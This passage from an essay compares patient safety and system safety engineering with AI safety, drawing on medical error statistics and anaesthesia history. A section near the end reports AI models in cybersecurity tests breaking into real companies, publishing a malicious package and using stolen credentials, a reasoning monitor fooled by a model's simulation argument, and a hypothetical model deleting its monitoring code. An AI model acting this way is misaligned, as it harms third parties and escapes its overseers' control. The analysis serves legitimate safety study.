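The shift to "error" is well documented. The Harvard Medical Practice Study led to four papers in a leading medical journal, and only Lucian Leape's framed the problem as error. In 1994 he introduced a wide medical readership to research on error from cognitive psychology, some of it prompted by the accident at Three Mile Island. Wears and Sutcliffe think the word caught on because it gave people an explanation of what had happened, hope of prevention, somebody to punish and a reason for the suffering.

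The preference for counting also appears in *Five Years After To Err Is Human*, where Leape and Donald Berwick asked for "strict, ambitious, quantitative, and well-tracked national goals".

The evidence about the departure of the safety scientists is thinner. Wears and Sutcliffe report that these scientists contributed substantially to a large conference on medical error in the late 1990s. In an interview, *‘Still Not Safe’ Book Details Patient Safety's Failure to Take Off*, Sutcliffe says that the book grew partly out of their research for the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation on how clinicians had quickly come to dominate the field, to the exclusion of psychologists, social scientists and engineers. She came away thinking that health care "really doesn't want to learn" from outside.

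Sutcliffe's best example of what the field lost concerns deaths after surgery. She explains in Hopkins Medicine's *Catch and Correct* (2020) that hospitals with high and low death rates have similar rates of complications, but the safer hospitals are better at rescuing patients once a complication begins. A hospital that only counted complications would miss this difference, while a researcher who watched nurses and doctors at work might see how they notice trouble early. But a physician, Jeffrey Silber, and his colleagues introduced the measure that captures it, called failure to rescue, in 1992 by counting deaths among patients with complications. Clinicians found the difference between hospitals using their usual methods, though observation is more likely to explain it.

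The weakest step in the argument is the last one, that care would have become much safer if safety scientists had stayed. This does not follow even if clinicians did push them aside.

### Other explanations for slow progress

In his 2021 history of the movement, Leape, a paediatric surgeon, writes that in all his years of operating it never occurred to him that teamwork was the key to better results. He also describes trying and failing to build a national system for checking doctors' competence. Schiff and Shojania, two physicians who reviewed the book in *Looking back on the history of patient safety* (2021), report that organised medicine fiercely opposed the effort. At least some of the movement's leaders were therefore challenging doctors' control of their own work.

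Schiff and Shojania call patient safety a successful social movement with few clear measurable successes. They offer explanations that have little to do with which profession led the field. For instance, hospitals rarely act on compelling evidence for employing more nurses and putting pharmacists on wards. A psychologist or an engineer leading the field would have faced the same budgets. Safety research also receives far less money than research into new treatments. Yet Schiff and Shojania accept part of the critics' case, since they complain that hospitals use up their resources on measurement, neglect interviews and observation, and buy devices designed with little attention to the people who use them.

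Their review also notes that the early patient safety movement largely overlooked diagnostic errors, although they are the most common cause of malpractice claims and arguably the errors that patients report most often. This counts against the simplest version of the claim, because diagnosis is a core skill of doctors, and a field that doctors dominated should have studied diagnostic errors first. Ease of counting may explain the neglect better than professional habit. A wrong dose shows up in a patient's notes, but a missed diagnosis may come to light months later in another hospital, if at all.

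The answer to who gained control is different in Britain. Sirrs describes patient safety in the National Health Service as an extension of state regulation and managerial oversight, which made injuries to patients a concern of the whole system and not just of clinicians. Wears and Sutcliffe could reply that some of the reforming managers were doctors, including the Chief Medical Officer. But if clinicians keep control whether doctors are defending the profession or regulating it, it is hard to imagine evidence that could disprove their thesis.

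Mannion and Braithwaite (2017), in *False Dawns and New Horizons in Patient Safety Research and Practice*, blame the methods themselves. They argue that single remedies, such as a hand-washing campaign or a compulsory investigation after every severe injury, have fallen short in a complex system. They want researchers to study how care usually goes right as well as why it sometimes goes wrong. But if Smith and Valenta are right about untrained safety leaders, a hospital that only changes its methods will again get disappointing results.

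The field has at least listened to its critics. *Still Not Safe* was the first book chosen for a book club at an international forum on quality and safety, according to BMJ's *Inaugural Book Club* (2023). The perspectives listed for the panel were those of a regulator, a patient, health services research, social science and management science, but not safety engineering.

### Anaesthesia: borrowed methods, clinicians in charge

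Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, published a study of anaesthetic mishaps with three colleagues in 1978. They used the critical incident technique, which American military psychologists had developed during the Second World War, partly by asking pilots about dangerous moments in flight. Cooper's team asked 47 anaesthetists about mistakes and equipment failures that had harmed a patient or could have, and collected reports of 359 preventable incidents. Human error was involved in 82% of them and outright equipment failure in 14%.

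Like the later patient safety movement, Cooper's team counted errors, most of which were human. But the team also examined the equipment involved and found that poor design had contributed to many of the errors. Common problems included breathing tubes that came apart and gas controls that people changed by accident, both of which a manufacturer can fix. A team can therefore count errors and also look for their causes in the system, provided that someone on the team knows how to look.

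Anaesthetists stayed in charge throughout. They led the specialty's professional society, which adopted the monitoring standards and in 1985 began a systematic study of malpractice claims. AORN (2005), an association of operating-room nurses, describes the study as the first coordinated attempt by any medical specialty to learn from its mistakes. David Gaba, an anaesthetist, brought simulators and aviation-style team training into the specialty. In *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care* (2000), he notes that anaesthetists make up only about 5% of American doctors.

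Supporters and critics of clinical leadership agree on much of this history. Warner and Warner (2021), in *The evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America*, treat collaboration as a key to the specialty's success. Wears and Sutcliffe credit engineers who became involved largely by luck and had the support of respected clinicians. Neuhaus and colleagues note that human factors specialists worked inside anaesthesia departments, not only as consultants on clinicians' projects. A dominant profession can therefore learn to study problems it lacked the methods for if it gives outsiders a lasting place in the work.

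Other specialties might not gain as much by copying this. An anaesthetist watches one patient through a machine for a few hours, which is fairly similar to flying an aircraft, so aviation methods fit well. Gaba thinks the specialty also attracts cautious people, because an anaesthetic is dangerous and does not cure anything by itself. High malpractice premiums also gave anaesthetists a financial reason to cooperate. A family doctor who sees patients for ten minutes at a time over many years has none of these advantages.

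The collaboration may also have faded. Neuhaus and colleagues mapped the keywords of anaesthesia papers that cited *To Err Is Human* and found that management, improvement and performance were more central than ever in 2012–2019, while human factors and safety culture had dropped out of the topic cluster they once belonged to. They conclude that a managerial agenda gradually took over the specialty's own approach. Their sample weakens this evidence, because an engineer writing in 2018 had little reason to cite a report from 1999, and the map would omit papers that didn't.

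Neuhaus and colleagues' figures show that outsiders' ideas remained influential. At least seven of the 20 authors these papers cited most, including Cooper, trained in psychology or engineering rather than medicine. But these citations don't show whether clinicians worked with psychologists or engineers.

### What money, posts and journals each contributed

Funding explains the preference for numbers better than it explains who did the research. Congress pushed AHRQ towards error reporting, and the government wanted probabilities for reactor accidents. Neither demand came from the medical profession or the engineers. But AHRQ also paid for research on fatigue and staffing, which suited psychologists and engineers at least as well as doctors, so its research topics can't explain why so many psychologists and engineers left the field.

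Long-term appointments are a more likely reason. When a grant ends, a psychologist may have to leave the hospital, while the clinicians on the same project stay. Leveson announced her accident model in about 2003, and because she had a professorship, she could still work on it more than 20 years later, whether or not an aerospace company wanted to pay for it. In anaesthesia, outsiders who worked inside a department saw operations every week and could follow up what they found. Very few AI safety papers study people, and the field could use the same arrangement. A company that wanted to know how tired staff respond to a model's warnings would do better to give a psychologist a permanent post on the team than to commission a single report.

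Journals seem to have excluded outsiders least. A leading anaesthesia journal published the study by Cooper's team, and *Reliability Engineering & System Safety*, known for mathematical models of failure, published a paper by Leveson in 2015. But journals did influence how ideas reached clinicians. The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident occurs when the holes line up. Neuhaus and colleagues think the picture was so appealing that many clinicians wrongly believed they understood the theory.

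Whether money or posts mattered more is still a matter of judgement, but AHRQ's records could help to settle it. Somebody could list the professions of the lead applicants for its safety grants in each year after 2000. If clinical reviewers were turning safety scientists away, the scientists' share of awards should have fallen while their share of applications held steady. If safety scientists were losing their posts, their applications should have fallen first.

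## Is AI safety a branch of safety engineering?

Machine learning is to AI safety roughly what hardware engineering was to early system safety. Most AI safety researchers know how to train and test models, so they mostly study models. Some safety engineers object that many causes of harm lie outside the model, and they recommend their own methods for finding those causes.

Two philosophers, Harding and Kirk-Giannini, distinguish a weak and a strong version of this advice. The weak claim is that people who build and use AI should borrow lessons and methods from safety engineering. The strong claim is that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, so a project counts as AI safety only to the extent that it applies safety engineering's methods to AI. Someone can accept the weak claim and still think most of the important work needs a philosopher or a machine-learning researcher.

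A university that accepted the strong claim would put its AI safety posts in the engineering school, teach every student hazard analysis and look for publications in journals such as *Safety Science*. A philosopher who studies whether intelligent machines would seek power would struggle to get hired there. A university that accepted only the weak claim could leave its posts where they are and appoint one safety engineer to teach a course. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries also affect whose work researchers have to read and which experts governments consult.

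### Dobbe's case for looking beyond the model

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has made the fullest case for applying system safety to AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons from Nancy Leveson's work, starting with her point that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system. For AI, that system includes the people who use the model and the organisations that set the rules.

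One of his examples is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Engineers can try to remove bias from the predictions, but if police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, they will still make more arrests there, and the arrest records may become training data for the next version. An engineer who tested only the model would miss this feedback loop.

Another example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and the press focused on that. Federal investigators agreed that the driver's inattention was the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and inadequate measures to keep them from trusting the automation too much. Uber could have fixed all of these without improving the car's software.

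In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) later applied the argument to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote for governments. He objects to two of the report's definitions. It defines a system as one or more models plus components such as a user interface or a content filter, which leaves out the user. It defines safety mainly as "avoiding harmful outputs". In his view, both definitions steer governments towards technical fixes, although the report itself states that these have serious limits.

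Dobbe uses two examples to show that reliability and safety are different. A highly accurate facial recognition system is reliable, but people with bad intentions can use it to marginalise a group. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but flying remains safe because forecasters update them with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, since nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing its use. He recommends simpler models for many safety-critical jobs.

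The argument works well for a hospital or police force that has chosen one use for a model. It is less convincing as advice to the developer of a model with millions of uses, because some hazards are present in all of them. A model that will break into computers is a problem for both a bank and a school, and the developer is in the best position to change that behavior. The weather example also depends on pilots being able to see that a forecast was wrong, whereas users often can't tell when a model's answer is wrong.

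Dobbe's recommendations mostly amount to the weak claim, and in 2022 he warned that expecting the methods to transfer easily to AI would be naive. He comes closer to the strong claim when he argues that nobody can say anything about safety without starting from the whole system.

### What the strong claim would exclude

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the strong claim because it would shut out work that researchers already regard as central to AI safety. They list several kinds:

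- theoretical arguments about advanced AI, such as the argument that machines with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources
- attempts to estimate how large the resulting risks are
- philosophical work on which values an AI system should follow
- governance proposals, such as requiring a licence to train models that use more than a set amount of computing power.

They would rather define the field by its aim of reducing harm from AI. Funders could then compare projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent. Under the strong claim, a funder would pass over a promising project because it used the wrong methods, and a company could advertise its commitment to safety while ignoring everything outside engineering.

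The list is probably too long. Leveson's description of system safety, which Dobbe quotes, includes political processes, the attitudes of managers, the legal system and the licensing of critical systems. A licensing scheme for large models would easily fit that description. Even the theoretical arguments might count as identifying hazards, which is how Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves classify experiments on models that learn the wrong goal. But if a defender of the strong claim stretches "engineering" far enough to include moral philosophy, the claim is no longer about methods and only renames the definition by aim.

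It is also unclear how many people hold the strong claim. Harding and Kirk-Giannini illustrate it with a 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, but the passage they quote describes an approach "inspired by" system safety, which sounds more like the weak claim. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's prediction that funders would neglect other work is a thought experiment. Wears and Sutcliffe's account of patient safety gives it some support, but their evidence is thin.

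### How broad the field already is

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed AI safety research to test the common belief that the field is mainly about human extinction. They searched two large databases of peer-reviewed work for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading titles, abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383 and sorted them by the risk each one addressed and the method it used.

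They found eight types of risk. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as a program misclassifying an image that is blurred or unlike anything in its training data. Other groups covered deliberate attacks, poor monitoring, and robots or software agents that do damage while learning by trial and error. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included most of the theoretical work on machines that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. The most common method was to design an algorithm and test it by experiment, and about 10% of the papers offered an algorithm with a mathematical proof.

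Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see AI safety as a natural extension of older safety work. They compare robust classifiers to reliability engineering and simulated agents to flight simulators. They hope this view will bring in people who care about safety but doubt predictions of extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want a broader field, but they expect an engineering label to narrow it. By "engineering", Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mean shared concerns, such as preventing failures, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini mean compulsory methods.

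The review shows that the peer-reviewed field was already broad, but its search terms affected what it found, since a search for "robust" returns many papers on noise. The search also ended on 1 November 2023 and left out online forums and most preprints. Silva later counted conference papers on safety and found that more than half of those published between 2020 and 2025 came out in 2025.

Two fields can have similar concerns without using each other's methods. The largest group of papers in the review is about making one component more reliable, which Dobbe and Leveson say is not the same as safety. A safety engineer could reasonably read the review as evidence that AI safety has repeated system safety's early focus on individual components.

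### The alignment researchers' reply

Many alignment researchers think the comparison with engineering misses the main danger. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, described that danger in a 2020 introduction to the subject, quoted by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, as the possibility that people will build autonomous agents much more intelligent than themselves, with goals that conflict with human ones. Perfect reliability would make such an agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Accident records would be little help, because nobody has operated such a machine before.

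Leveson would agree with much of this, since she too rejects reliability and past data as guides to new software. The deeper disagreement is about intent, because a model may look for a way around a safeguard and a stuck valve will not. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused and only trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs much stronger and more expensive protection. Investigators therefore have to find out why the model deleted the code before choosing a remedy.

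Computer security is the engineering discipline that deals with intelligent opponents. Safety and security have traditionally been separate fields, with separate methods for arguing that a system is acceptable. An alignment researcher looking for help with a deceptive model might therefore learn more from a security engineer than from a safety engineer.

### Claude's break-ins as a test case

During 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations while taking cybersecurity tests. Each test asked the model to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July:

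- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four separate runs, and obtained several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
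- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised that the target was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

A safety engineer would start with the testing arrangements, as Anthropic did in July. The company and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about internet access. Neither had checked every connection before the tests began, and nobody watched the logs while the models worked. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits. Anthropic began investigating only after OpenAI reported a break-in by OpenAI's own models, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had contacted had noticed anything. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

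The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* took a similar view after the fourth incident. It described the cause as a problem in the test supply chain, because the same partner had built all the tests. The incidents resemble Moerdijk, where the operators also acted on a false belief.

An alignment researcher would ask why the models kept going when the evidence suggested that the targets were real. To find out, Anthropic had by September restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the changes made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the task history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real but treated it as part of the exercise, and it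 attacked much less often after seeing hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model carried on in most of its reruns, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck.

Anthropic then withdrew its July diagnosis, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. The revision is fairly credible because a company has little to gain from announcing that its product behaved worse than it first thought. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently, with access to staff and transcripts.

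The system-safety explanation correctly identifies isolation as the quickest remedy. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, and isolation would have stopped all the models whatever their reasons for acting. But isolation is not always an option, because many customers want agents that can use the internet. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

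Other barriers can fail for reasons that only an alignment researcher is likely to anticipate. Anthropic tested several automatic monitors on the old transcripts. One kind reads the model's reasoning after the event, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. An engineer who counted the reasoning monitor as an independent layer of defence would have overestimated the protection.

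The two approaches overlap most in training. Anthropic found that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Some could be solved only by cheating, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April the company stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and in that time flagged more than 10% of them for problems. To see how such tasks affect a model, it trained one on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and no model without that training misbehaved as much.

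This experiment shows that bad training tasks can produce such behaviour. It does not show that they caused the real incidents, for which Anthropic found no single root cause, but it does link a model's goals to ordinary pressures on staff. A safety engineer could find out why reviewers dismissed the warnings, and an alignment researcher could find out what the model learned as a result.

The case supports the weak claim and counts against the strong one. Safety engineers could have found the open connection, but they would have needed machine-learning researchers to discover that three models had done similar damage for different reasons. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, how they behaved and which safeguards were active. An investigating team would therefore need both kinds of expertise, as well as access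 to the models and their reasoning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which adapts system safety methods to AI, warns that incident reports rely largely on public data and so leave out a model's reasoning. Outsiders with only public data could have studied the misconfiguration but not rerun the models.

### What borrowed methods have found so far

AI companies have been slow to adopt systematic hazard analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no structured method for finding hazards. Mylius applied STPA, Leveson's method, to a published safety argument about an AI agent working inside an AI company. The analysis covered staff, monitoring software and the agent, and found causes of harm that a less structured search might miss.

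That is a modest result, because no other team analysed the same system by another method. The blind comparison at the fertiliser plant was better evidence for STPA than anything yet available from its use on AI. The effort required at least looks manageable. Mylius cites a Google pilot on the reliability of its online services, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that had probably contributed to at least four major incidents.

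*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports an STPA study of software that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. The hazards included an unlogged model call, documents that come from different versions of the model without anyone noticing, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. None of these involves a scheming model, but an investigator reconstructing an accident would badly need the missing log.

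Safety cases have attracted more interest. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry introduced them formally in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reviewed the versions that alignment researchers have proposed. All three belong to the University of York's doctoral centre in safe AI, so they know the older practice well and have a professional stake in it.

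Feakins and colleagues mainly complain that alignment researchers write the safety case too late. In most proposals, the case for releasing a finished model is that tests have found nothing seriously wrong with it. In aerospace, engineers start the case with early design decisions and continue it until the aircraft is scrapped. They test engines against bird strikes, but they don't call an aircraft safe just because it hasn't crashed in a test. Feakins and colleagues also found technical mistakes. One proposal links evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of new cyberattacks, without explaining why that evidence is sufficient.

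The Claude incidents support the complaint about timing, because Anthropic had found no sign of misalignment that severe in its tests before release. They also show why the York remedy is hard to apply. An aircraft engineer can usually explain how a design decision makes a wing stronger, but Anthropic could not fully explain why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did, even with its own training records. AI developers can copy the form of a safety case now, but they need more alignment research before they can complete the part about training.

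Outside reviewers have begun to check such arguments. In 2025 METR reviewed a pilot risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little danger of sabotage. METR found the evidence clear and reasonably complete, but thought some conclusions might be overconfident. For example, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but Anthropic did not say precisely which tasks it meant.

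The terms of these reviews have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

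## Whether the older fields reduced harm

A safety field can grow for decades without making anyone safer. Grants and papers on patient safety multiplied after *To Err Is Human*, yet Bates and Singh still considered the frequency of harm to patients unacceptably high in their 2018 paper, *Two Decades Since To Err Is Human*. The numbers of people, papers and grants measure how much work a field does. Finding out whether the work helps requires counting injuries or crashes and estimating how many there would have been without it.

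The reduction in harm is hard to estimate because prevented accidents can't be counted. Banas asked in 1977, "How does one determine the costs of what does not happen?" He could put a price on the F-14's fuel vent only because the Navy was about to fire a missile past it. Usually, when an engineer moves a vent or a nurse removes a tube, nobody learns whether anyone would have died otherwise. Researchers therefore compare rates, such as accidents per 100,000 flying hours. But a rate can fall for reasons unrelated to safety research, or rise because people have started looking harder for harm.

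### Finding harm in case records

Most estimates of harm in hospitals come from two-stage record reviews, like the one in *Adverse Events in Hospitals* by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). Nurses read the records of 770 randomly chosen Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. They looked for "triggers", or clues to possible harm, such as a note that the patient had fallen. Doctors then read the flagged records and decided whether care had caused an injury, how serious it was and whether better care would have prevented it.

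The reviewers found harm in 25% of patients. The harm was temporary in about half of these cases. In the rest, it prolonged the patient's stay, required life-saving treatment, or caused permanent damage or death. The doctors considered 43% of the events preventable.

The measured rate of harm depends heavily on what reviewers count as harm. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates et al., 2023) found at least one adverse event in 23.6% of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. The Harvard study of 1991 had found adverse events in 3.7% of admissions. The newer study also counted temporary harm, according to Fierce Healthcare, and better detection of infections may have added cases, so the higher rate does not mean that hospitals had become six times as dangerous.

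Hospitals' own incident reports are a worse guide. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that hospitals had missed 49% of the 299 injuries that the reviewers had found in 2018, often because staff did not think of them as harm. In 2012 the inspector general had put the share missed at 86%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. A hospital that went from missing 86% of injuries to missing 49% would record more than three times as many, even if its care did not change.

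### The dispute over deaths

Researchers have published estimates both far below and far above the Institute of Medicine's 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year. One reason is that a review of a few thousand admissions contains very few deaths. In 2,809 admissions, Bates and colleagues found seven deaths from adverse events and judged one preventable. American hospitals admit roughly 35 million patients a year, so that rate corresponds to about 12,000 preventable deaths a year. Because this estimate is based on a single death, the true number could be anywhere from a few hundred to about 70,000.

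*Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (Landrigan et al., 2010) reviewed 2,341 admissions to ten North Carolina hospitals. According to Stanford Children's, medical errors caused or contributed to 14 deaths. The same arithmetic gives about 210,000 deaths a year, 17 times the Massachusetts figure. However, "contributed to" is a looser test than "preventable", so the two reviews counted slightly different things.

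Another difficulty is that many patients who die after an error were already close to death. In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer asked 14 doctors to review 111 deaths at veterans' hospitals. The doctors thought better care would probably or definitely have prevented 6% of the deaths. But they estimated that, with better care, only 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months or more in good mental condition.

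Death certificates give much lower figures. *Association of Adverse Effects of Medical Treatment With Mortality* used them to estimate about 124,000 deaths from the effects of treatment between 1990 and 2016, or fewer than 5,000 a year. This estimate is almost certainly too low, because doctors often record the patient's disease as the cause and leave out the mistake. At the other extreme, Martin Makary and Michael Daniel of Johns Hopkins University combined earlier reviews in 2016 and estimated about 250,000 deaths a year, which would make medical error the third leading cause of death in the United States.

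Bates and Singh criticise some of the methods behind these totals, but they report that many experts believe the number of deaths is in the hundreds of thousands. The Massachusetts study, which Bates led, gives little support to a number that high. The estimates vary so widely that nobody could detect even a halving of deaths by comparing totals from different studies. Detecting a trend requires repeating the same method over several years.

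### What repeated measurements show

Landrigan and colleagues used the same method to review admissions from every year between 2002 and 2007. Reviewers read the records in random order so that a gradual shift in their standards would not look like a change in care. According to NEJM Clinician, the researchers chose North Carolina because they considered its hospitals leaders in patient safety.

Nurses working inside the hospitals found 25.1 harms per 100 admissions. The rate fell by an estimated 1% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from a 6% fall to a 4% rise. Over five years, that range compounds to between a 27% fall and a 22% rise. The Institute of Medicine had called for a 50% cut in errors within five years, and harm in these hospitals almost certainly did not fall by that much.

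Harm may still have fallen by a smaller amount. Outside nurses also reviewed the records, and in their reviews preventable harm fell by 8% a year, or about a third over five years, though the decline narrowly missed statistical significance. The study was too small to detect a change in the most serious injuries. It also covered the years when many of AHRQ's first grantees were still doing their research or publishing it, so hospitals had little time to use the results.

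Nationally, HHS OIG found harm in 27% of Medicare patients in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018. The 2018 figure is based on 770 patients and has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

AHRQ's figures are more encouraging. Its scorecard tracks hospital-acquired conditions, which include falls, infections and pressure ulcers. Bates and Singh report that the rate of these conditions fell from 145 per 1,000 admissions in 2010 to 115 in 2015. With a revised baseline, AHRQ found a 13% drop between 2014 and 2017 and estimated that this drop saved 20,700 lives. AHRQ calculated that number by multiplying the events avoided by the extra risk of death from each kind of event, so its accuracy depends on those risk estimates.

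The average also hides differences between conditions. In AHRQ's *Declines in Hospital-Acquired Conditions*, injuries from drugs fell by 28% and infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium, by 37%, but pressure ulcers rose by 6% and surgical infections by 8%. Progress also differed between groups of patients. From 2010 to 2019, adverse events fell by 31% to 39% among patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia or major surgery, but stayed level among other patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital care was getting safer before pandemic hit, study shows*.

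HHS OIG and AHRQ can both be right, because HHS OIG counts any harm its reviewers find, while AHRQ counts only the kinds on its list. Medicare uses a similar list to reduce payments to hospitals with high rates of certain conditions, but only 5% of the events HHS OIG found were on it. A hospital could therefore reduce every kind of harm on Medicare's list and hardly change the total HHS OIG counts.

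The newest national figures, in AHRQ's *Patient Safety Learning Labs Advance Research and Practice* (2025), show that adverse events among Medicare patients fell by more than a quarter, from 83.1 per 1,000 discharges in 2021 to 59.4 in 2023. Much of that drop may be recovery from the pandemic. AONL's *COVID-19 surges linked to greater risks for all hospitalized patients* reports 97 adverse events per 1,000 admissions in weeks with many COVID-19 patients and 59 in weeks with fewer, so hospitals had already achieved almost exactly the 2023 rate in those quieter weeks.

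A comparison with 2019 would help, but it would be hard to interpret. AHRQ's *Quality and Safety Review System (QSRS)* explains that the agency changed its measuring system in 2020. The old system's last data are for 2019, so no year has data from both systems to show how much of any difference comes from the change of method. ASPE's *Environmental Scan on Targeting Improvements in Patient Safety Through Alternative Payment Models* (2026), a review for a federal advisory committee, concludes that progress since *To Err Is Human* has been slow and has sometimes stalled.

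### The fall in central-line infections

The clearest success is in reducing infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors put into a large vein to deliver drugs and fluids. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube and kill the patient. These infections are easier to count than most harms because a laboratory can identify the bacteria and staff know how many days each patient has had a line.

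Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins led a programme called Keystone to prevent them in Michigan's intensive care units. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, list the five practices it promoted:

- washing hands
- cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, a disinfectant
- using sterile clothing and drapes when inserting the line
- choosing the vein under the collarbone where possible
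- removing lines that patients no longer need.

Staff had a checklist of these practices and a trolley stocked with the equipment. The programme also trained units in teamwork, held workshops every six months and let each unit compare its infection rate with those of other units.

Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU*, reported that the mean infection rate across 103 units fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient had a catheter) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. This is an 82% drop, but they estimated a 66% reduction with their statistical model. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. A few units with very high rates probably inflated the starting mean, which was much higher than the median.

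Every unit took part in the Keystone programme, so the study could not show how far rates would have fallen without it. Dixon-Woods and colleagues report that, in a later comparison, deaths in hospital fell more in 95 Keystone hospitals than in 364 hospitals elsewhere in the region, but deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly.

Marsteller, Sexton and colleagues (2012) gave stronger evidence in *A multicenter, phased, cluster-randomized controlled trial to reduce central line-associated bloodstream infections*. They randomly assigned 35 hospitals to start the programme in March or October 2007. By the end of that year, the infection rate had fallen from about 4.5 to 1.3 in the first group and from 2.7 to 2.2 in the second, which had only just begun. The first group had further to fall because it started with a higher rate, but the second group's rate also dropped sharply once its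 hospitals had used the programme for longer, so the programme probably had a real effect.

England then tried the programme, called Matching Michigan, in more than 200 units. The final rate in adult units was 1.48, almost the same as Michigan's. However, the units joined in four groups at different times, and those still waiting to join improved as fast as those already taking part. Infections that began outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell just as quickly. A simple before-and-after study, without these comparisons, would have made the programme look very successful.

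Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units to find out why the programme had added so little. Of the 17 that took part, one transformed its practice, five strengthened work they were already doing and 11 changed little. The health department had promoted nearly the same practices since 2007, two years before the programme began, and hospitals had been required to report some infections since 2001. Many staff resented what they saw as another order from the government. The organisers also dropped regular teleconferences after poor attendance, so units had less contact with each other than in Michigan.

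The United States extended the programme to more than 1,000 units. *Eliminating central line-associated bloodstream infections* (Berenholtz, Lubomski and colleagues, 2014) reports that the mean infection rate fell by 41%, from 1.96 to 1.15. The study again had no comparison group, and the low starting rate suggests that many units had already improved. Bates and Singh put the total fall since *To Err Is Human* at about 80%. According to *Data Analysis Shows Hospitals Are Running More Safely and Efficiently in 2025* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2025), the rate in mid-2025 was 24% lower than in late 2019. Those figures come partly from the hospitals' trade association, but they suggest that the pandemic did not permanently reverse the gains.

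### How much credit research deserves

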